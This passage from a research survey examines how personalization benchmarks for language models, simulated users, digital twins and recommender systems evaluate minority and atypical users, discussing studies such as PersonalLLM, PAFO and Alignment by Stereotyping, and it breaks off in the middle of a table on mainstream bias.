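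Zhang and colleagues took their test users from chatbot votes and PRISM, in versions that Ryan and colleagues had filtered for difficult and highly personalizable data. They didn't select users by nearness to a prototype. However, their check on minority groups is partly circular because it uses the prototypes to define the groups. In PRISM, they calculated accuracy for the group around each prototype and then averaged the groups equally, although the groups ranged from 18 to 930 samples. The average was 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% across all samples.

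Accuracy varied between groups with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, which is less than the 4.7 or so that chance alone would produce in a group of the median size, 105 samples. This is good evidence that the method doesn't neglect small clusters. But it isn't evidence about people who are far from every prototype, because the method still puts each of them in the nearest group.

The same check would miss J, whose accuracy is only 25%. Of the nine clustered users in the earlier example, A to D have a group accuracy of 100% and F to J have 85%. The average of the two groups is 92.5%, and the accuracy across all nine users is 91.7%. These two figures differ by less than a point, as they do in PRISM.

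The groups also depend on the model's descriptions of people. If the model wrongly describes J as liking lists, it will group J with people who do, and J will count as typical. A measure from outside the method, such as the support rate calculated from people's actual choices, would avoid this.

### When the designers' reasons are enough

Researchers can usually get enough data from each person without testing only the most active people. In the product-rating data that Chen and colleagues merged, 22,375 of 22,500 people had at least 60 reviews, enough for 40 in the history and 20 for scoring. Testing only the 100 most active users can support a claim about heavy users, which is close to what Tan and colleagues wanted to make, but not a claim about LaMP's users in general.

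Saving compute is a good reason to test few people. Chen and colleagues trained a separate adapter for every user and repeated this four times with different test items, and for product rating they ran some methods on only 20 of the 100 people. But saving compute doesn't explain why they chose the most active people. Training on a random 100 would probably take less time, because their histories would be shorter.

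Privacy and licensing restrictions can rule out a whole kind of writing. Tan and colleagues left out one LaMP task because they couldn't access its private data, and Sui and colleagues left out LongLaMP's email task because the emails require a license. A person may want something different in a private email than in a public review, so results on the remaining tasks may not carry over to the excluded ones.

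Reproducibility is the best reason for keeping an old set of test users. Sui and colleagues followed Tan and colleagues' protocol, so they could compare their method with eight others on the same people. The comparison is fair for those people, but the methods may rank differently for everyone else. Researchers who want comparable results can report results on both the old test set and a random one of the same size.

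## Experiments with simulated users whose preferences are known

Simulation can show how well a system serves the people a benchmark leaves out, because researchers can calculate which of any two responses a simulated user would prefer. They can identify the atypical users in advance, score a system on all users, and then recompute the score without the atypical ones.

### How PersonalLLM makes minority users identifiable

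*PersonalLLM* contains 10,402 open-ended requests, each with eight answers written by strong language models from 2024. A simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted average of scores from ten reward models, with weights that sum to 1. Given two answers, the user prefers the one with the higher score. The dataset includes all the reward models' scores, so anyone can calculate a choice's exact support rate, which is the share of other simulated users who would make the same choice. Doing this with real people would require everyone to judge everyone else's pairs of answers.

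The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a whole into random shares, with a setting called α. A large α gives all users nearly the same even mix, so they agree about most answers. A very small α puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model. *PersonalLLM* tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 and warned that if α is too low, users cluster very tightly around the ten reward models.

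The method of simulation also affects how much users disagree. *PersonalLLM* compared 1,000 of its weighted users with 1,000 written personas, using a single reward model to judge what each persona would like. A majority of the personas chose the same answer on close to 90% of requests, while a majority of the weighted users did so on only about half. A benchmark that relies on written personas may therefore contain few people like J, even if its makers sample the personas at random.

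### A ranking that depends on fifteen users

Zhao and colleagues built their 100 simulated users with PersonalLLM and gave each one 20 choices for training and 20 for testing. Each choice was between the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers of the eight. The 15 users with the lowest support rates formed the minority.

They also simulated 500 users with DSP, a dataset that has answers to each request in five styles. Of these users, 60% preferred the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority were the users who preferred one of the other three styles (entertainment, literature and normal), with 5% for each. Each pair compared an answer in the user's preferred style with an answer in one of the other four, chosen at random.

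The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. BTL is a standard reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. VPL, like GPO, learns a representation of each user from their past choices. P-RLHF learns a separate embedding (a set of numbers) for each user. Reweighting and regularization add fairness corrections to personalized training. PAFO is Zhao and colleagues' own method.

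| Method | PersonalLLM: all | Majority | Minority | DSP: all | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |
| VPL | 81.3 | 86.7 | 50.3 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 30.9 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 88.8 | 34.0 | 71.6 | 78.2 | 33.7 |
| P-RLHF | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 90.1 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| Regularization | 87.3 | 90.1 | 71.3 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
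| PAFO | 88.7 | 91.1 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

On PersonalLLM, a test of majority users alone would rank GPO above BTL, although GPO is worse overall. Statistical theory predicts this kind of reversal. GPO's lead on the majority is only 16 of 1,700 choices, which could easily be chance, but even calling the two methods tied would be misleading because GPO gets 68 fewer of the minority's 300 choices right. Its minority accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually predicts the opposite of what these users want.

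The other six methods rank in the same order whether or not the test includes the minority, and PAFO is first either way. In this population, a majority-only test would have shown PAFO to be the best method but understated its advantage. PAFO beats BTL by 3 points on the majority and 18 on the minority.

On DSP, a majority-only test would be almost useless for comparing the methods. All seven score within 2.6 points of each other on the majority, while their minority scores range from 31% to 74%. BTL and PAFO are nearly tied on the majority, at 78.76% and 78.72%, so the test would not show a 43-point improvement for the minority. Reweighting would rank last, even though it has the second-best minority score.

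### Where the improvement comes from

Most of those 43 points come from P-RLHF, the personalization method that PAFO builds on. P-RLHF alone scores 69.7% on the DSP minority, 38 points more than BTL. PAFO's fairness step adds the other 5 points.

Zhao and colleagues first train a general model on everyone's choices, then continue training copies of it on minority users' choices to make specialist models. They then train a single model to reproduce the specialists' score differences for minority users and the general model's for everyone else. This final model works without a label for the user's group.

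In one example, the user prefers the literary style. Asked for three things a job hunter needs, one model answered in rhyming verse and another with a plain numbered list. P-RLHF scored the verse 3.8 lower than the list, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a probability of about 2% that the user prefers the verse. PAFO scored the verse 0.66 higher, which means a probability of about 66%.

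A specialist used alone does even better on the minority, reaching 82.7% accuracy on DSP, but its majority accuracy falls to 49.4%. Someone choosing a model with a benchmark made up entirely of atypical users would therefore pick one that is no better than chance for 85% of the population.

### What the BTL baseline sees

How to interpret GPO's failure depends on whether BTL receives information about each user. Zhao and colleagues describe BTL as standard reward modeling and give it no user embedding. However, their general formula includes the user's history, and their prompt template puts answers the user liked earlier before each new question. They don't specify whether BTL uses this template. If it doesn't, GPO served the minority worse than an unpersonalized model. If it does, both systems are personalized, and BTL's score is weak evidence of how an unpersonalized model would perform.

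The design of DSP allows a rough check. A model with no information about the user can only rank the five styles in one order for everybody. If it ranks them by popularity, it will predict every choice of the academic users and three quarters of the business users' choices. The third style ranks above two of its four possible opponents, the fourth above one and the fifth above none, so the model's accuracy averages 25% for the minority who prefer those styles and about 93% for the majority.

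BTL's scores of 79% and 31% are lopsided in the same way, though its majority score is well below that ceiling. On DSP, BTL probably makes little use of whatever it receives about each user. The same is probably true of VPL and GPO, whose scores there are within about 2 points of BTL's for both groups. A method designed for personalization can evidently give everyone much the same predictions, and a majority-only test wouldn't reveal this.

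### A study in which GPO served the minority best

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. It took a majority vote on each pair, calculated how often each user agreed with the majority, and counted anyone who agreed less than half the time as a minority user. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so someone who chose at random would agree at least half the time on average. A much lower score means the person actively disagrees with the others.

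By this measure, only one user in the three datasets was in the minority. User 8 in Dong and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM agreed with the majority vote on 33% of pairs. Each of the eight users in that version was a single reward model instead of a mix. The table shows how accurately each method predicted User 8's choices, with averages calculated from the accuracies that Dong and colleagues report for each user.

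| Method | Average of users 1–7 (%) | User 8 (%) | Average of all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model with user embeddings | 88 | 57 | 84 |
| Separate model for each user | 82 | 71 | 81 |
| Shared model given the user's ID | 79 | 36 | 73 |
| Standard reward model | 77 | 35 | 72 |
| VPL | 77 | 35 | 72 |
| GPO | 71 | 81 | 72 |
| Reward model before training on these users | 65 | 40 | 62 |
| Language model shown similar past choices | 47 | 60 | 49 |

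The method with the best average, a shared model with user embeddings, was only a little better than chance for user 8. A separate model trained only on user 8's choices did much better, because other people's choices couldn't outweigh them. Without user 8, the shared model's average lead over the separate models would have been 6 points instead of 3.

GPO was the best method for user 8, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it was the worst for the minority. GPO and the standard reward model are level across all eight users, but without user 8, GPO would be 6 points behind. Testing only majority users would therefore make GPO look worse than it is in this experiment and better than it is in Zhao and colleagues'. GPO also scored below 50% on two users who were not in the minority, so it doesn't fail only on atypical users.

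Several differences between the two experiments might explain this. Zhao and colleagues gave the methods 20 training choices from each of 100 users, while Dong and colleagues had only eight users and trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 choices. They also used different base models. In any case, one person is too few to establish that GPO is good for minority users in general.

The other two datasets had no minority users, for different reasons. P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset built from opposing preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. Each user agreed with the majority vote on only 51% to 59% of pairs, so there was hardly a majority to deviate from. TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used the five people who had made the most choices. Each of the five agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of pairs, and most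 methods performed about equally well. These were the only real people in the study, and they were too similar to test how well personalization serves a minority.

### Personas that defy stereotypes

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied a different failure, in which a model makes claims about a user that the available information doesn't support. They created 150 personas, divided equally into stereotypical, counter-stereotypical and neutral groups. The stereotypical personas include a software engineer who goes rock climbing and reads science fiction, and the counter-stereotypical ones include a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights competitively. "Atypical" here means an unexpected combination of traits assigned by the persona's writer, not rare preferences about answers.

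Twelve models each saw three facts about a persona and completed six tasks, such as writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's home. Another model, acting as judge, classified 143,616 claims in their responses. A human labeled 400 of these claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

The models made unsupported claims less often about the atypical personas. The rate was 44.8% for stereotypical personas, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones. Every model's rate was between 4.0 and 10.5 percentage points lower for counter-stereotypical personas than for stereotypical ones. A benchmark of only stereotypical personas would overstate how often these models make unsupported claims across all three groups.

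About two thirds of the gap comes from claims based on stereotypes, which made up 12.7% of all claims about stereotypical personas and 7.6% of those about counter-stereotypical ones. A likely explanation is that the three facts give the models less opportunity to guess from a stereotype. For example, a model may be less likely to assume that a kindergarten teacher is otherwise typical after reading that the teacher has just lifted 500 pounds.

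The judge scored whether claims were supported by evidence, not whether they were true, so this doesn't mean that the models describe atypical people more accurately. A claim that the software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design counts as unsupported even if it is correct. Guesses from stereotypes should be right more often for people who fit them, so a model could make fewer unsupported claims about atypical people and still get more of those claims wrong. The judge also checked claims against each persona's full profile, and comparing the error rates from that check between typical and atypical personas would test accuracy more directly.

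The choice of personas also affects how the models rank. GPT-5.4-nano had the third-lowest rate of unsupported claims for stereotypical personas, 3.0 points below GPT-5.5's. For counter-stereotypical personas, its rate was the sixth-lowest, 1.7 points above GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4-nano dropped in the ranking because its rate improved less than the other models' rates did between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical personas.

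### Earlier results from federated learning

Researchers in federated learning were comparing results for individual users several years before these studies. Federated learning trains a model across many devices or organizations, called clients, without collecting their raw data. In personalized federated learning, each client gets a model adapted to its own data. The clients in these experiments usually differ in the data they hold, such as images of different objects, rather than in taste, so the results apply to chatbot preferences only by analogy.

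Divi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning*, reviewed 12 methods and found that only one method's paper analyzed fairness between users. They then tested four methods on ten clients, dividing images among the clients in three ways. In one division, PersFL had the highest average accuracy (59.6%), but they judged pFedMe (59.2%) the fairest. pFedMe's improvements were more even, and its worst client scored 57.3%, compared with 56.9% under PersFL.

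Choosing the method with the better average would have lowered the worst-served client's score very little here. Every client also scored higher with any of the four personalized methods than with the shared model, where the lowest client score in this division was 45.3%.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested more methods and datasets in *pFL-Bench* and found less consistent results. On handwritten characters divided by writer, most personalized methods raised accuracy for the worst-served clients, from 69% with a shared model to as much as 80%. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, personalized methods often lowered accuracy for these clients. The shared model scored 45%, while one method that groups clients into clusters scored 0%. On both tasks, the method with the best average accuracy was not the best one for the worst-served clients.

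More recent methods try to protect those clients during training. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only three shared models and lets each client use the one that fits its data best. Training gives more weight to clients for whom all three models work badly. However, the paper's proven guarantee covers the average shortfall across clients, so a client unlike all the others could still do much worse than average.

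### How far simulated minorities resemble real ones

Simulated users in PersonalLLM always make the same choice when they see the same pair of responses. This makes low scores easy to interpret, because inconsistent choices can't be the cause. But real people change their minds, and Dong and colleagues estimate that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If people with rare tastes are less consistent than others, a simulation will overstate how well any system could serve them.

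The pairs may also be easier than real ones. Zhao and colleagues always compared a user's favorite of eight answers with the least favorite. Real users often choose between two answers they like about equally, and no system can predict those choices well.

The designer of a simulation chooses how large the minority is, and this largely determines how visible a failure on the minority is in the average. On DSP, BTL is 47 points less accurate for the minority than for the majority. With 15% of users in the minority, this puts the overall average 7 points below the majority's accuracy. With 1% in the minority and the same gap, the average would be half a point below, which few readers would notice. The gap would probably change too, since the model would have less minority data to learn from. These experiments can't establish how large the minority is among real chatbot users.

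The number of distinct tastes is much smaller than the number of users. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value that *PersonalLLM* tried in its main comparison. At this setting, nearly all of a user's weight usually falls on one of the ten reward models (the squared weights add up to 0.99 on average, where 1 would mean that one model has all the weight). The 100 users are therefore close to ten users, each copied about ten times, and the 15 minority users may represent only two or three tastes. Their 300 test choices are much weaker evidence than 300 choices from people whose tastes differ.

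Because the ten tastes are about equally common, a user has a low support rate mainly when one reward model scores answers very differently from the other nine. That difference may have little to do with human taste. One of the ten models listed in *PersonalLLM* is a "cost" model, which developers normally train to give more harmful answers higher scores. If the simulation uses its scores unchanged, a user built from it would tend to prefer the answer it rates as more harmful. Few real people with unusual preferences are likely to be unusual in this way.

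*PersonalLLM* compares its simulated population with real people using opinion-survey questions. The distribution of the simulated answers had a similarity of 0.839 to that of the US population, where 1 is a perfect match. This was higher than for any of the language models in the original survey study. But the score doesn't check which answers occur together in the same person, so a population could score well without containing realistic individuals. *PersonalLLM* also notes that no one has tested its users for bias or for how well they match any particular subgroup.

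Checking whether a simulation represents atypical people requires comparing each simulated user with a real one. *PRISM-X* (2026) allows this comparison because it simulated real participants in PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings described earlier. It gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, description of their own values, and written instructions for a chatbot. Each simulated user then ranked the four conversations that the real participant had held with different models. In a second condition, the simulated user held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them, which is closer to how a benchmark would use simulated users.

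If the twins match typical participants' rankings better than atypical participants' rankings, replacing people with twins could hide failures even in a benchmark that sampled its participants well.

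## Questionnaire studies that compare models with real individuals

Researchers can use questionnaires to check directly whether a language model can stand in for an unusual person. A real person answers a set of questions, and a digital twin (a language model prompted with data about that person) then predicts that person's answers. Researchers compare the two sets of answers for each person. Because everyone answers the same questions on the same scale, researchers can also easily measure how far each person's answers are from other people's. Chatbot votes rarely allow this because people vote on answers to different requests.

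A model that gets someone's attitudes wrong may still write replies the person likes. These studies therefore test only one part of personalization, which is working out what someone is like.

### Personality scores from Facebook posts

Di Cursi and colleagues studied the 125 Facebook users, out of 250 in the public version of the dataset, who had each written at least 25 posts. The models read a person's posts and then rated 60 statements as that person, on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". Twelve statements measure each of the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use most often: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. Each trait has a score from 1 to 5, and the error is the distance between the model's score and the user's own.

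The models were GPT-4 and three small open ones (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), all far behind the models available in late 2026. When GPT-4 rated one statement at a time, its average error on Openness was 0.50. The error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest Openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. A benchmark that tested only the middle half would report an error of 0.4 and miss the lowest quarter, where the error is almost three times as large.

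The low error for the highest quarter shows that an extreme score need not be rare. The median Openness score was 4.25 out of 5, so everyone in the top quarter scored close to the typical user, while scores in the lowest quarter varied much more. GPT-4 did badly on people whose Openness scores were far from most others', and those people were all at the low end of the scale.

It is less clear how much GPT-4 learned from the posts. The main baseline, a score drawn at random from the distribution in a large earlier survey, had an average error of 0.68 on Openness. GPT-4 beat this overall but did worse than the baseline in the lowest quarter. Random draws are easy to beat because their own variation adds to the error, so giving everyone the same sensible score is a harder baseline. If Openness scores followed a bell curve with this sample's standard deviation of 0.62, giving every user the median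 would produce an average error of about 0.49, as low as GPT-4's with the posts.

The researchers also ran the models without any posts. This test is similar because a model that knows nothing about the users gives practically the same answers for all of them. GPT-4's error on Openness was 0.58 without posts, so the posts helped a little. Gemma's was 0.47 without posts and 0.49 with them. Posts helped atypical people most convincingly when GPT-4 rated all 60 statements at once, where they improved its results on Agreeableness, especially for the lowest quarter.

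### Measurement noise and cautious guesses

Measurement noise is one reason errors can be larger at the ends of a scale, even if a model is no worse at predicting atypical people. Someone with a very low Openness score probably is low in Openness but also happened to rate a few statements lower than usual that day. If they took the questionnaire again, their score would tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Even a model that predicted the person's true Openness perfectly would be wrong about the part of the score that was due to chance.

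This effect is too small to explain GPT-4's errors. If a fifth of the variance in Openness scores is noise and the scores follow a bell curve, a model that predicted everyone's true Openness perfectly would still have an average error of about 0.24 in the lowest and highest quarters and 0.20 in the middle half. Noise would therefore make the error slightly larger at the two ends than in the middle, and equal at both ends, whereas GPT-4's errors at the two ends were 1.1 and 0.2.

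Another experiment by Di Cursi and colleagues rules out noise more directly. They gave the models a user's five trait scores instead of posts and asked for questionnaire answers to match. Because the target was the recorded score itself, any noise in it could not make a perfect answer look wrong. GPT-4 beat the baselines in all three score ranges for Extraversion and Neuroticism. The three smaller models were often little better than the baselines at one or both ends of the scale. These models made unusual people look more average even when the prompt gave those people's exact scores. Some of the remaining error may come from the models filling in a different questionnaire, which dates from 2017, after the Facebook users had taken theirs.

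Cautious guessing better explains the errors with posts. Suppose the lowest quarter of users average 3.4 on Openness, the middle half 4.25 and the highest quarter 4.8, which roughly fits this sample. A program that guessed 4.6 for everyone without reading anything would have errors of about 1.2, 0.35 and 0.2, almost the same as GPT-4's. Such caution can be reasonable, for the same reason as the shrinkage described earlier.

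Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, measured this pull toward the average in two panels of Americans. They took each twin's error (the twin's answer minus the person's) and calculated how it changed as the person's own answer rose. A slope of 0 means that the error doesn't depend on the person's answer, and a slope of −1 means that the twins' answers don't follow people's answers at all. The slopes were negative throughout. On its own, though, a negative slope is weak evidence of a problem, because the slope always equals

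r × (standard deviation of twins' answers / standard deviation of people's answers) − 1

where r is the correlation between twins' and people's answers. Unless the twins vary more than the people do, any imperfect set of twins has a negative slope. With a correlation of 0.2 and equal variation, the slope is −0.8.

In Zhang and Ma's tests on personality questions, the slopes were closest to 0 when the model had a person's full record and farther from 0 when it had only demographic facts. Giving the model only the earlier answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as giving it the full record. The twins' predictions were cautious, but they did reflect relevant information when it was available.

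The twins' answers varied too little. Zhang and Ma also adjusted them afterwards to match the distribution of people's answers, which added variation but lowered the correlation with the real individuals.

Whether a guess was reasonable matters for deciding how to improve a system, but a reasonable guess is no better for a user with low Openness, whose twin is still wrong by more than a point.

### Accurate answers that miss individual differences

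Cautious twins can also score well on average while capturing very little about individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. Its participants came from one of the panels that Zhang and Ma later used, and each had already answered more than 500 questions. They took part in 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant.

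Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each outcome, then averaged the correlations.

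| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

When the model was given all of a person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 0.119 higher than that of random answering. It achieved 88% of that improvement with no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between using all the earlier answers and using only demographic facts was small enough to be chance.

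Average accuracy can be high even when twins miss individual differences. Suppose nine users answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a tenth answers 1. Twins that always answer 5 have an accuracy of 1 for the nine users and 0.33 for the tenth, which averages 0.93. But these twins are all identical, so they don't reflect how the tenth user differs from the others. Peng and colleagues set the correlation to 0 when twins' answers don't vary, as in this example.

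Personal data can also improve the correlation without improving accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' example, one person answers 2 and another answers 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each wrong by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Similarly, on a question about feeling a lack of control, using all the earlier answers instead of demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907.

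The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even when the twins were given all the earlier answers, their responses were closer to the model's answers with no personal data (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's answers (0.252). Newer models available at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The highest average correlation in any configuration was 0.232.

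Peng and colleagues also found that twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Cautious guessing could explain the result for political moderates, who probably give fewer answers near the ends of a scale. It is a less obvious explanation for education and income, but the twins answered factual questions almost perfectly, so they may have matched well-informed people better. The analysis compares demographic groups and doesn't show whether twins are less accurate for people whose views are rare.

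Noise also limits how accurate any twin can be here. In an earlier test on this panel, twins were 72% accurate. This was 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers when asked again, which implies that people matched themselves about 82% of the time. Dividing twins' accuracy by this figure corrects the average for noise, but it can't explain differences between people because it assumes that everyone is equally consistent. Panel members repeated 17 tasks, so researchers could calculate the limit for each person and check whether it is lower for those with unusual answers.

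### A survey in which personal data helped more

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with a long-running German household survey. They built twins of 500 participants from up to 766 of each person's answers and tested them on 183 other questions. In one setup, the model Qwen 3 was about 65% accurate with no personal data and 76% with all of it, a gain of almost 11 points, compared with 1.4 in Peng and colleagues' study. The highest correlation in any setup was 0.590, and Qwen 3's twins varied about as much as the real people.

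Kinzinger and Hartmann then split the questions into thirds by how accurately the model answered them with no personal data. Giving the model the full record instead of only basic demographic facts improved accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest. Personal data helped most where the model's default answer was often wrong, which is also where an atypical person needs it.

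This is evidence against the idea that twins inevitably turn everyone into an average person. But it groups questions by difficulty rather than people by how typical they are, so the extra accuracy could still have gone mostly to fairly typical people. The easiest third of questions also had little room to improve, because accuracy there was already close to 90%.

The subject matter probably also helped. About two thirds of the test questions concerned migration and integration, housing, employment or income, and only 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many facts about a person's life follow from others, so someone who is retired, for example, is unlikely to report a long commute. Taste in chatbot answers may be much harder to infer from a survey record.

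### When a profile pulls people toward their group

Personal data can make a model's answers less individual if the model treats the data as a label for a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in seven models, using 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each model answered 55 of the survey's questions with no information about the person, with a profile, or after a conversation. The profile listed the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

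For each demographic group, such as people of similar age, Zhong and colleagues took the median human answer to every question as the group's center. Their homogenization rate is the share of people for whom

distance from the model's answers to the group center < distance from the person's own answers to the group center

They calculated it separately for the six attributes in the profile and averaged the results.

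A low homogenization rate doesn't mean that the model predicts people's answers accurately. For example, suppose a questionnaire has two questions with answers from 1 to 10, and a group's center is (5, 5). A member who answered (2, 6) is 3.2 from the center. If the model predicts (4, 5) for this person, its prediction is only 1 from the center, so the person counts as homogenized. If the model predicts (9, 9), its prediction is 5.7 from the center and the person doesn't count as homogenized, even though (9, 9) is much farther from the person's real answers than (4, 5) is.

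To check that, Zhong and colleagues also measured alignment, the correlation between the model's answers and each person's across the 55 questions, averaged over people. The dialogue columns below show averages over two topics, career advice and investment advice.

| Model | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, dialogue | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, dialogue |
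|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.9% | 52.4% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

When given a person's profile, GPT-5.1 gave answers closer to the group center than the person's own answers in 80.8% of cases. As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, whose answers were closer to the center about 50% of the time.

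This baseline shows that GPT-5.1 doesn't answer like a randomly chosen member of the group, but the model may still be making a sensible, cautious guess. Someone who knew only a person's age group would usually do best by guessing the group's typical answers. Those guesses would be at or near the center for everybody, so the homogenization rate would be close to 100%. By this standard, 80.8% isn't high for a model that knows only a few demographic facts.

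Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rates. For five of the models, including GPT-5.1, the real rates were higher than chance would explain on all six attributes. This shows that these models moved people toward their own groups, not just toward a general average, but a sensible guess based on the profile would do that too.

Comparing the groups with each other gives stronger evidence of stereotyping. With a profile, five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, by up to 77% for QwQ-32B, though GPT-5.1 did not. Caution can't explain this, because a cautious guesser has no reason to make groups more different than they really are. It also can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched people less well with a profile than with no information.

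Adding dialogue lowered the homogenization rates, but it probably didn't help the models represent unusual people. Another model invented the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained no further true information about the person's values. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group center without getting closer to the person's own. Its homogenization rate fell to 32.4%, but its alignment also fell, from 0.61 with a profile to 0.56, slightly below its alignment with no information.

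Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the four models gave answers clearly farther from the group centers when given a real conversation than when given a profile. Real conversations could contain information about what makes someone unusual. However, this test measured only distance from the group center, not from the person's own answers, so it doesn't show whether the models used that information correctly.

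### Grouping people by separate questions

Di Cursi and colleagues grouped people by the same score that the models had to predict, which almost automatically makes cautious guesses look worse at the ends of the scale. Grouping people by their answers to other questions largely avoids this problem. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) grouped 1,000 participants from five published studies of privacy and AI this way. The models had to predict answers to questions such as how often someone shares personal identifiers with a chatbot. On most scales, only an exact match counted as correct, and the best model was right 40.4% of the time.

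Flemings and Annavaram described each person by two numbers, stated concern about privacy and experience with AI, both relative to other participants in the same study. They assigned each person to the nearest of five fixed centers. The table shows average accuracy for four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, when given no personal data and when given the person's answers about attitudes and experience. The last row averages the groups, weighted by size.

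| Privacy concern | Experience with AI | Users | Accuracy without personal data (%) | Accuracy with personal data (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 161 | 33.9 | 37.3 | 3.4 |
| High | Medium | 226 | 33.9 | 42.4 | 8.5 |
| Medium | Medium | 187 | 39.9 | 41.5 | 1.6 |
| Low | High | 221 | 35.4 | 36.5 | 1.1 |
| Low | Low | 205 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 3.3 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 3.7 |

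With personal data, the hardest people to predict were those with low concern and a lot of experience. They made up 22% of the participants and remained the hardest group when the researchers moved the cluster centers. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that the models treat experience with AI as a sign that someone is willing to share data, when these people are more careful. If so, the errors come from a wrong assumption about a common kind of person, not from distance from the average.

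A person's distance from the average affects accuracy more when the models have no personal data. The models then tend to predict as if each user were average, and they are most accurate for people with medium concern and medium experience. Personal data raises accuracy by only 1.6 points for this group, but by 8.5 points for people with high concern and medium experience, who become the easiest to predict. An atypical group can therefore gain the most from personalization, as the shrinkage model predicted.

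These figures suggest that a benchmark that tested only average users (the medium group) would overestimate accuracy by roughly 4 points without personal data and 2 points with it. The benefit of personal data would appear to be 1.6 points instead of 3.7. With 187 people answering about nine questions each, the 2-point difference could be chance, but the 4-point difference probably isn't.

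## Evidence from recommendation logs, chatbot votes and stand-in judges

Researchers have studied how systems serve some users worse than others longest in recommender systems, which keep records of what real people watched, bought and reviewed. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar records liked. If few people share someone's taste, the system has little relevant data to base recommendations on. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) defines mainstream bias as the tendency to give better recommendations to people with mainstream tastes. The paper distinguishes this from popularity bias, which can lead a system to recommend popular items more often than others.

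### Recommendation quality by user group

Zhu and Caverlee (2022), in *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning*, tested a neural-network recommender on a public set of film ratings. They ranked the users from least to most mainstream and divided them into five equal groups. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, did the same with film ratings, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl.

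Both studies hid some of each person's items and scored the system with NDCG@20. This score adds up credit for each hidden item in a person's top 20 recommendations, with more credit nearer the top, and divides the sum by the highest possible total, so a perfect list scores 1.

| Data | How the study measured "mainstream" | All users | Least mainstream fifth | Middle fifth | Most mainstream fifth |
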